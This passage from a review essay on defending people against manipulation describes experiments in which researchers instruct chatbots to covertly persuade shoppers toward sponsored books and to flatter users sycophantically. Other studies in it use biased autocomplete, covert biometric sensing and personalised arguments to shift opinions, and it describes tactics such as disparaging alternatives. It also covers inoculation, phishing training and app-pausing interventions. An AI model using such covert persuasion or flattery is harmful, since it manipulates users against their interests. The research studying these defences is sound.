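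| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. Five leading AI models of early 2026 persuaded about equally well.

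The warning told people beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and the labels showed which ones. With the search engine as the baseline:

effect without the warning = 61.2 − 22.4 = 38.8 points

effect with the warning = 55.5 − 22.4 = 33.1 points

share removed = 1 − 33.1 ÷ 38.8 = 15%

With the neutral chatbot as the baseline, the share is 17%, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Judging by Salvi and colleagues' standard errors, the data fit anything from a drop of about 12 points (a third of the effect) to a rise of about 1 point. The labelled version also ran in a separate study two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two.

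Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced its influence more than telling shoppers about that intent did. Hiding it cut the effect by 20.5 points, or 53%, because the models described sponsored and unsponsored books more evenly to avoid notice. A covert seller apparently has to give up some sales, but the covert chatbot still sold far more sponsored books than the search engine did.

The influence was slow, since the median participant took about 11 minutes over the whole study. Without labels, most people did not notice it. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. With labels, people knew about the promotion and more than half still chose a sponsored book, so many of them seem not to have controlled its influence. The labelled group's low detection score is harder to interpret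 because the question was about bias, and some people may not have thought of a labelled promotion as bias.

Part of the problem may be that the labels drew attention only to the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to code the persuasive tactics in the conversations, and checked their coding against that of two people. The chatbot praised nearly all the sponsored books, and often tied them to the shopper's stated tastes. But the two tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice played down the alternatives. The chatbot added caveats and warnings to the unsponsored books, or described them so flatly that the shopper had no reason to be interested. Since the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbot used in each conversation, these are correlations. If they reflect a real effect, a shopper who discounts the praise for a book labelled "Sponsored" may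 still believe the faint criticism of the other four, and so correct only part of the bias. In the labelled version, the chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. About a third kept it, with no reliable difference between versions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. The proportion keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points among people who had used the search engine, which could be chance. It fell by about 5 points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

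Salvi and colleagues take the stable choices as a sign of genuine conviction, but participants could only swap their book for cash, so anyone who now wanted a different book couldn't show it. The fall was just as large in the group that had seen the warning and labels, which suggests that they learned something new from the debriefing. They already knew which books the shop was promoting, but probably not that the researchers had told the chatbot to talk them into buying those books.

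### Influence through the user's own words

Autocomplete suggests words while users are still working out what to write. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested whether biased suggestions also change what people think (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026).

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing, and could accept them with the Tab key. A third group got no suggestions but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinions on testing and on several unrelated topics, which helped disguise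 the study's purpose.

People who wrote with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The tool had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so it did more than supply information. Timing and repetition might explain some of the difference, because the list appeared once, before the writing began, while the suggestions kept appearing as people wrote.

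The second experiment tested warnings. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 now supplied the suggestions, which leaned left or right depending on the topic. Participants' opinions again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's opinions did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift.

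The result surprised the researchers, who had expected a warning to work as it does against misinformation. Mor Naaman, a member of the team, told Scientific American that they had warned people the AI "is going to be (or was) biased, and nothing helped". Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the researchers as saying that they based the messages on those in real AI applications.

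This influence also took minutes, and most people did not notice it. Most of those who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had affected their thinking. The failure of the warnings suggests that the influence was also uncontrolled, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Someone who reads that the tool is biased and then finds each suggestion reasonable may decide that the warning doesn't apply to what they are reading. They would then not meet the first of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, which is noticing the bias.

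Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, gave Dolan three possible explanations for why writing changes opinions:

- People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written, because the mismatch feels uncomfortable.
- They may work out what they think by looking at what they wrote.
- Writing may bring one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments may still be there when the survey asks for an opinion.

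A warning seems most likely to help in the second case, because people could tell themselves that the software had written some of the sentences. In the third case, people still remember an argument even when they know where it came from.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested words. That counts against the idea that people simply mistook the AI's sentences for their own views, although these users may have made the suggested points in their own words. Users also chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest in other ways.

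The experiments measured opinions soon after writing, so they cannot show how long the shift lasts. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a message would work better if it appeared beside the biased suggestion. Live manipulation detectors are based on the same idea.

### Lower trust without less influence

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how warnings about a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong, affect users' perceptions of it and its influence on them. The 2,610 participants each described a real conflict with someone in their life and exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified.

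One group saw no label, and the others saw a banner above the chat throughout. The table gives each banner's effect compared with no label, in Cohen's d. A banner that worked as a defence would make people less sure they were in the right and more willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief that they were right | Intention to repair the conflict |
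|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | Under 0.08 either way | Under 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, and this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The bare AI notice, the focus of recent legislative proposals on social uses of AI, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about flattery significantly reduced trust, perceived objectivity and interest in using the chatbot again. None of the banners significantly changed people's belief that they were right or their intention to repair the conflict.

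The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a result as a null only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15, which they considered large enough to matter. For people's belief that they were right, the intervals for the two flattery warnings extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20, so a worthwhile effect remains possible. The reduction of 0.09 under the longest warning is also close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance, which did reach significance. The evidence for a null is firmer for people's intention to repair the conflict, which the longest warning could have raised by at most about 0.09. The experiment had no group that talked to a chatbot without the flattery, so the share of the flattery's effect that the warnings removed cannot be calculated.

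The flattery acted over a whole conversation rather than instantly. The banners told users about the tactic, but the published results do not include the number who recognised it in the replies they received. Someone could easily agree that chatbots flatter people and still think this one was right about their sister.

In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each, in which a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot argued against one of their opinions. During two of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation. They then had the remaining two, one with sensing and one without.

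Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot with sensing as much more persuasive than the one without (3.75 against 2.33 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards, the difference shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer statistically significant. But Wei and colleagues found no reliable change in how often people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's position. Across all four conversations, this happened 53% of the time with sensing and 26% without.

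This looks like another case in which disclosure changed people's view of the persuader but not its influence on them. The experiment can't establish that, because the conversations after disclosure always came last. Participants could not unlearn that the chatbot was using sensing, and by then they had also argued with it twice and got used to the headset. Their ratings fell abruptly between the second and third conversations rather than gradually, which fits an effect of disclosure, but only a comparison between separate groups could confirm it. With 24 people, the study could also easily have missed a real effect of disclosure on opinions.

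Participants did not notice the sensing at first, and its effects stayed hard to see even after they knew about it. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The influence again worked over minutes, although the chatbot could respond to bodily changes that people may not have noticed themselves. It is unclear how much the signals mattered, because the chatbot was instructed to adapt to the user's state only in the conversations with sensing. In those conversations it asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions, which alone may have made it seem more persuasive.

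People can also notice an influence without disclosure. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three anonymous drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI assistant for up to ten minutes and ranked them again. The assistant, which ran on GPT-5.4, argued for a ranking that the software had assigned regardless of the investor's own. For half the investors, it tied each argument to personal facts such as their job, age or income. It also matched its writing style to the personality of half the investors, chosen independently of the first half.

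| Outcome | Arguments not tailored to the person's life | Arguments tailored to the person's life |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Noticed the tailoring (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |

Within minutes, the tailored arguments led people to change their rankings more often, even though people noticed the arguments and felt their influence. They did not rate the assistant as more trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. Matching their personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

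Rahman and colleagues did not test a warning, though, and they could not vary whether people noticed the tailoring separately from the tailoring itself. People who noticed it might have moved even further if they hadn't. The investors may also have been happy to be persuaded. Someone close to retirement has a good reason to care more about risk, and a reminder of their age could improve their choice. But since the software assigned the AI's rankings without regard to the person, moving towards them could not have been an improvement on average. The tailoring also affected only how people ranked the stocks. When people rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, their ratings moved towards the AI's position by almost exactly the same amount with and without tailored arguments.

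### A warning that reduced the uptake of AI errors

The best evidence that a warning can work comes from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). In a simple task, participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue samples, which contained dark and light cells. A majority of a particular colour meant that the patient had the disease, and participants practised until they could apply this rule.

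They then classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation displayed above each one. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on the other ten, which all had the same mixture of colours, 60% of one and 40% of the other. Finally, they classified 25 more samples without the AI. Their errors on the 60/40 mixture showed whether they had followed the AI's bias while using it and whether they kept that bias afterwards.

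In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, one group read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, and the other did not. The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that received no AI advice.

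| Experiment and group | Errors on the critical samples with the AI on | Errors after it went off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: No information about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the warning cut errors by nearly half, both while the AI was on and after it was turned off. Warned participants made about as many errors as unwarned ones on samples where the AI was right, so the warning did not simply make them reject the AI's advice. The generic deepfake warning did worse because it also made people doubt a real video.

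The third experiment allows a calculation of the share removed, because the group without AI advice shows how many errors people make on their own:

share removed with the AI on = 1 − (32 − 4) ÷ (35 − 4) = 10%

share removed after it went off = 1 − (15 − 6) ÷ (24 − 6) = 50%

The second and third experiments used the same warning. Combining them gives rough figures of 30% with the AI on and 59% after it was turned off, both calculated using the third experiment's baseline.

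Vicente and Matute acknowledge that in the third experiment the warning did not protect people while the AI was on. They argue that it did protect them afterwards, because the warned group no longer made significantly more errors than people who had never seen the AI, whereas the unwarned group did. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens this argument. Similarly, in the first experiment, the students who read "20% wrong" made the fewest errors, but not significantly fewer than those who read "80% correct", so it doesn't establish that one wording is better. The overall result is still credible because the warned group made fewer errors in every comparison and the second experiment found a clear difference.

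This influence was neither fast nor hidden, since the second experiment took people about 14 minutes and the recommendation appeared above every sample. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who received advice said that the AI had made errors, whether or not they had read the warning, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. They still followed its advice on about a third of the samples where it was wrong, so they had only partial control over its influence.

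### Explanations for the difference

No single experiment has compared these warnings, so any explanation of their different results has to rely on differences between the studies.

| Study | What the warning told people | Could they check the AI's advice? | Did the warning reduce its influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | AI can be biased and make errors | Yes, by looking at the sample | Clearly in one of two experiments with the general warning |
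| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote certain books | Hardly, since the chatbot described the books | Perhaps slightly |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The suggestions are biased | Only against what they already knew | Not detectably |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong | Only against their own memory of the conflict | Little, if at all |

Making warnings more specific doesn't seem to be enough. The warning that worked in the second diagnosis experiment was among the vaguest, while the "Sponsored" labels showed exactly which books the chatbot was promoting. Specific information helped more in Mahlberg and colleagues' attention experiments, where people were told precisely what they were about to see. Shoppers can't tell from a label on one book which of the chatbot's remarks about the other books are unfair.

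Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through their feelings. A warning addresses people's considered opinion of the chatbot, but the banners in their experiment did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for by it. This could explain why people trusted the flattering chatbot less but still felt vindicated by it. The explanation is a hypothesis, because the experiment did not vary those feelings separately. It also fits the other failed warnings less well, because a suggested sentence about fracking offers the writer little emotional comfort. The researchers also suggest that the third-person effect may stop people from applying the warning to themselves.

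Feedback may matter too. Before the diagnosis task, people classified 12 practice samples. On the first six, the software showed them whether they were right and made them correct any mistake, so they started with good evidence that they could do the task without help. People in the other experiments had no comparable chance to find out how good their judgement was. An effect of feedback would fit Pearson and Le Pelley's finding that people learned to look away from a coloured circle when looking at it made them lose rewards. But Vicente and Matute gave every group the same practice, so their experiment cannot show how much it contributed.

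The best-supported explanation is that warnings help when people can check the AI's advice against something else. Vicente and Matute's data include a small test of this. After the AI was turned off, people also classified five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, the unwarned group classified 66% of these in the direction of the AI's earlier bias, and the warned group 59%, a difference that could easily be chance. The first experiment found no reliable difference either. So the warning reduced errors when the picture showed the right answer, but had no detectable effect when it didn't. With only five samples per person, though, this comparison is fairly imprecise.

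Prior knowledge seems to help in a similar way. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment in which biased AI search answers strongly shifted people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, where voters rank the candidates. A flattering tone had a smaller effect. People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less susceptible. Among the investors in Rahman and colleagues' study, 39% of the more experienced changed their ranking, compared with 52% of the less experienced, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Neither study assigned people their level of knowledge, so something else about the more knowledgeable people may have protected them.

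People may not check advice even when they can. In the third diagnosis experiment, the answer was visible in every critical sample, and people working alone got 96% of them right. When a wrong recommendation appeared above the sample, even the warned group got only 68% right. They may have stopped looking carefully, or the recommendation may have made a close mixture look different.

The book experiment probably made checking harder than it is in real life, because Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online. Those who took the warning seriously therefore could not use independent reviews to reconsider their judgement. The same warning might better protect a shopper who can look up reviews.

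## Inoculation and training

People who learn that a chatbot may flatter them still have to work out what its flattery looks like and how to answer it. Inoculation is meant to prepare them by combining a threat with a weakened attack that is refuted in advance. The threat is the realisation that someone may attack their beliefs and succeed, which gives them a reason to prepare. The forewarnings that Wood and Quinn reviewed supplied only the threat.

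McGuire first tested the method on beliefs that people rarely hear questioned, such as the belief that everyone should brush their teeth after each meal. He expected these beliefs to be easy to attack because people have no practice defending them. In experiments published in 1961, he and Demetrios Papageorgis gave students either arguments for such a belief or refutations of arguments against it, and later attacked the belief. The refutations protected it much better than the supporting arguments did, even against objections the students had not met before.

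The role of threat in inoculation has less support. In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation and found an average effect of about d = 0.43 compared with no treatment, but more threat did not lead to more resistance.

Newer versions teach people to recognise manipulation tactics instead of teaching them answers to particular arguments. *A Psychological Vaccine Against Misinformation*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes a short video about false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. The video shows Anakin Skywalker in Star Wars telling his mentor that anyone who is not with him is his enemy, then explains why that doesn't follow. In *Bad News*, a browser game released in 2018, players learn the tactics by using them to build a following for made-up news. *Combining different inoculation types to increase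 student engagement and build resilience* (Trecek-King and Cook, 2023) classifies such methods as passive or active, and adds an experiential kind, in which a teacher fools students and then explains how.

### How fast recognition would have to be

Recognising a tactic is not enough if the person has already tapped the button. In a model that the psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan published in 1984, an action races against the attempt to stop it, and whichever finishes first determines what the person does.

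Suppose shoppers who see a countdown take 1 second on average to tap "Buy now", and their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. If they need 1.3 seconds to recognise the tactic and stop, they will stop only about 16% of their taps. If practice cut that time to 0.7 seconds, they would stop about 84%. So training has to make recognition fast and connect it to a response that needs little thought, such as closing the page.

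In most inoculation experiments, participants judge headlines without a deadline. The results show whether people learn to recognise manipulation when they have time, but not whether training helps them do it quickly.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

Someone who rejects more false headlines after playing a game may have become better at spotting them, or may now reject more headlines of every kind. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by measuring discrimination, the ability to tell true from false:

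d′ = z(share of false headlines rejected) − z(share of true headlines rejected)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations.

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |
| After training that only adds suspicion | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |

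A researcher who looked only at false headlines would think that both kinds of training worked equally well.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes two critical studies that found inoculation only made people more suspicious. Supporters of the method responded by re-analysing 33 of their own experiments, with 37,025 participants. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information. This is the best evidence that inoculation teaches people a skill, though ideally independent researchers would confirm it with new experiments.

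Inoculation may teach people to recognise manipulation rather than falsehood. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, reports five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines with and without emotionally manipulative wording. Inoculation helped people recognise manipulative wording but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. They improved at that only when inoculation was combined with an accuracy prompt, which drew their attention to whether headlines were true. Even then, they improved by believing more true headlines, not by rejecting more false ones. A headline can be both manipulative and true, so people who spot the manipulation still have to judge whether the claim is true.

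In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified 13 groups of persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims, then taught them to some of 749 American adults. The full lesson also reminded people that using a persuasion tactic does not make a claim false. All participants then rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7.

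The lesson widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on average, which could easily be due to chance. On topics people said were unfamiliar, it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall. People probably judge familiar claims by what they already know, so learning about tactics adds little.

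Guo and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings. After the full lesson, only 4.1% of explanations for false claims named one of the tactics, compared with 1.3% among people who had no lesson. People may have used the lesson without mentioning the tactics, but it seems that the tactics often did not come to mind, even though people had just finished the lesson and had as long as they liked to think.

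### Decay and boosters

The protection from inoculation fades. In Banas and Rains's meta-analysis, it weakened after about two weeks. In 2021 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported experiments in which people played either *Bad News* or Tetris and then rated headlines. In one, with 151 people who were tested at regular intervals, the benefit lasted at least three months. In another, with 194 people and no tests in between, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after two months. The regular tests may have unintentionally boosted the protection by giving people practice.

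Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* summarises five experiments by Maertens and colleagues, with 11,759 participants. The protection from texts and videos could last a month, while the protection from games seemed to fade faster. Booster sessions that strengthened people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer. Forgetting therefore seems to be an important reason the protection fades, and a reminder can partly make up for it.

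Forgetting is a problem for training meant to defend against fast influence. People can take the time to recall a half-forgotten lesson when judging a headline, but not in the second before they tap a button.

### Lessons about AI

Few researchers have tested inoculation or similar lessons against influence from AI, and their results are mixed. Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026) examined whether people can resist flattery from chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels in that study did not stop the flattery from making people overconfident in political discussions. But a label mostly warns people of a threat, so this result is weak evidence about inoculation that also gives a full refutation.

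In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru gave some high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Across the study, students followed 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The lesson did not significantly reduce this, but students who had read the text ignored more of the correct suggestions. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. They had read that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but they still had to find the mistakes in the puzzles themselves.

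Teaching people to use a chatbot differently may work better than teaching them to doubt it. Chatbots often repeat users' mistakes back to them as advice. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested a lesson on AI and prompt writing. After the lesson, the chatbot copied users' incorrect rankings less often and gave better advice, but users' errors still spread into its answers. Because the gain came from better advice, the study doesn't show that people became more resistant to bad advice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) likewise reports that a lesson improved how students regulated their use of AI in a science task.

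Specific instructions also seem to help people detect deepfakes. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (Huang and Hu, 2025) compared warnings, detection tips, and both together. The tips improved detection and made people more confident in their ability to detect deepfakes. A week later, accuracy was still high in all conditions, though confidence had fallen in some. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested five kinds of training, including written tips, a game, and repeated practice with feedback, on 1,200 Americans. Training improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without making them distrust real ones.

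However, *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) found no significant benefit from warning people beforehand about typical flaws in deepfake videos, such as odd shadows and speech glitches. Participants were right 65.6% of the time but 77.6% confident on average, and those who were warned seemed more confident. Overconfidence could make people less likely to check a video by other means. Tips about visual flaws also become outdated as the software improves. Detecting a deepfake may not protect people from its influence either, since Clark and Lewandowsky's participants often relied on a video they had accepted was fake.

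Help from a chatbot doesn't necessarily train people to spot misinformation themselves either. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged news more accurately while talking to an AI that corrected their mistakes, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. Tiredness may explain part of the decline. Another likely reason is that the AI spotted the misinformation for them, so they got little practice.

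### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails imitate a trusted sender to get people to click a link or reveal a password. Phishing training is the closest thing to a field test under time pressure, because employees handle these emails in the middle of other work. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months.

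Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the simulated phishing emails. The researchers also tested embedded training, which appears as soon as someone clicks a link in one of these emails. Trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Witts also reports this figure in *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

The content of the email mattered far more than the training. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 1.82% of recipients clicked a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. That 29-point gap is about 17 times the effect of the training, so an attacker could easily cancel out the benefit by switching to a more tempting subject.

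Repeated attempts reduce the benefit further. By the eighth month, more than half of employees had clicked at least one phishing link. Suppose an untrained employee has a 7% chance of falling for each of ten emails, and training lowers that to 5.3%. Their chance of making at least one mistake is then:

without training: 1 − 0.93^10 = 52%

with training: 1 − 0.947^10 = 42%

The trained employee is safer, but attackers often need only one employee to make one mistake.

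The trial is better evidence against training as employers usually deliver it than against training in general. UC San Diego reports that three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the embedded lesson, and a third closed the page immediately. The University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training* reports that people who completed interactive lessons were less likely to fall for later emails, but this may be partly because people who finish lessons are more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues found that people who completed more lessons of some other types could be more likely to fail later. That may also reflect who took the lessons, since people saw them only after clicking.

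### Practising against dark patterns

*DPTrek*, a course on recognising and coping with dark patterns, gives people much more practice. *From Awareness to Action* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its five modules, each about one type of pattern. Learners first use a simulated website and see what happens if they fall for the pattern, such as an unexpected charge. They then reflect on the experience, read about the pattern, and try another simulation with feedback.

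Ye and colleagues randomly assigned 38 people to take the course or only read its teaching text. Both took just over 20 minutes on average. Participants then had to protect their interests on new simulated websites, without guidance.

| Type of dark pattern | Coped after reading the text | Coped after DPTrek |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging (repeated requests) | 26.3% | 89.5% |
| Sneaking (hidden information) | 36.8% | 63.2% |
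| Obstruction | 81.6% | 97.4% |
| Interface interference (such as preselection) | 76.3% | 97.4% |
| Forced action | 28.9% | 78.9% |

Ye and colleagues report overall success rates of 85.3% with the course and 44.2% with the text. But the text group's five scores average about 50%, so the real gap is probably nearer 35 points than 41.

Reading may have helped very little. Before any teaching, people taking the course coped with 47.4% of their first simulations, about the same as the other group managed after reading the text. The simulations differed, so the comparison is rough. The course did not make people better at naming the types of pattern (44.2% in a quiz, against 47.4% for the readers), but it did help them identify the consequences (87.4% against 73.7%). They had apparently learned what to do without learning the vocabulary, which is promising for a fast defence.

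The results are far from showing that people can resist dark patterns in everyday life. Besides the simulations, Ye and colleagues measured only quiz answers, opinions of the course and comments in interviews. The tests came straight after the lessons, so participants knew what kind of trick to expect, and there was no later test of what they remembered. Most participants were also well-educated students from one university.

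The largest gains, on nagging and forced action, depended partly on what counted as success. People could succeed by leaving the website, which could mean giving up a purchase, or by reporting it. The course had taught them both responses, but several participants objected that these are impractical when they need to buy something.

### Making resistance automatic

Supporters of training could reply that a single short lesson is a poor test, and that people who practise for long enough might learn to resist as automatically as an experienced driver brakes. Basic research supports part of this. In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had people search for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. After 2,100 trials, the participants could do this quickly and with little effort.

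The researchers then swapped the two sets, so people had to look for the letters they had learned to ignore. Performance fell so far that people needed nearly 1,000 more trials to get back to where they had started. Practice had made the search automatic because each letter always called for the same response. The cues in manipulative messages are less consistent, because a countdown is sometimes real, a warm recommendation is sometimes right, and designers can change a tactic once users have learned to resist it.

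An implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, then I will do Y", needs much less practice. It links a cue to a response in advance. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that such plans helped people achieve their goals (d = 0.65). A 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues covered 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. This makes such plans the best-tested way to give a deliberate choice some of the speed of a habit.

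Some of the experiments resemble the problem here. In one that Gollwitzer and Bernd Schaal described in 1998, students did dull arithmetic while attractive commercials played. Students who had planned to ignore the commercials whenever they appeared did better than those who had only resolved not to get distracted.

Brandon Stewart and Keith Payne (2008) tested a faster response. In their task, people see a Black or white face for a moment and then have a fraction of a second to identify an object as a gun or a tool. They typically mistake tools for guns more often after a Black face because of a racial stereotype. People who planned to think "safe" whenever they saw a Black face showed less of this bias. Their plan seems to have changed the automatic response, whereas knowledge alone did not in Neely's experiment.

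That result shows resistance can be fast, but it may not last. In 2016 Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine ways of reducing automatic racial preferences, including implementation intentions. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. Thomas Webb and colleagues found in 2009 that plans to resist smoking worked for people with weak or moderate smoking habits but not for those with strong ones. Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues found that a plan not to do something can backfire by strengthening the link between the cue and the unwanted habit, so planning a replacement is safer.

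A shopper could plan, "If I am told to hurry, then I will check the price on another site." The cue is easy to notice, and the response replaces the hasty purchase. But there is no such cue when the shopper doesn't notice the influence, such as an item's position in a list or a chatbot's faint criticism of rival products. The shopper could instead tie the plan to their own action: "If I am about to pay, then I will compare this with the budget I wrote down." That plan doesn't require them to recognise any tactic, although it takes effect only after the preference has formed. None of these experiments tested either kind of plan against a persuasive chatbot.

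## Prompts, pauses and monitors at the moment of choice

Someone who plans to compare prices before paying still has to remember the plan when the payment page appears. Suppose 80% of shoppers read a warning about false countdowns, half of those readers remember it when they see a countdown a week later, and 60% of those who remember it act on it. The warning then changes what 24% of shoppers do. If the warning appears beside the countdown instead, nobody has to remember it, and the figure rises to 48%, assuming the same percentages read it and act on it.

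Good timing isn't enough, though. The "Sponsored" labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop and the banners above Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering chatbot were on screen while people used the chatbots, but they did little to weaken the chatbots' influence. Other researchers have tested prompts that interrupt people or react to what a chatbot has just written.

### Pausing before an app opens

The phone app one sec interrupts users when they try to open an app they want to use less, such as Instagram. It makes them wait a few seconds while it shows a message, then asks whether they want to continue. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 people for six weeks. After the interruption, people gave up on 36% of their attempts to open an app. They also made 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Overall, Grüning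 and colleagues report that one sec reduced actual openings by 57%.

These figures compare people with their own first week, and people who have just installed an app to help them cut down might have done so for a while anyway. The researchers also have a stake in the result. Riedel developed one sec, and the app's website names Grüning as its lead scientist.

A separate online experiment, in which 500 people chose whether to watch viral video clips, tested each part of the interruption on its own. The option to quit reduced viewing most, and the delay also reduced it. The message asking people to think about their choice had no effect, although it was the part most like a warning.

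The Danish field experiment on teenagers' phone use mentioned earlier, reported in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), also used a version of one sec. After two weeks of normal use, the authority randomly assigned 269 teenagers to one of three interventions for four weeks. One group had to wait six seconds whenever they opened a social media app, and could then continue or quit. Another had to set a time limit for each session, and had to do a small task, such as tracing a pattern, to get more time. The third had to say why they were opening the app and how they felt.

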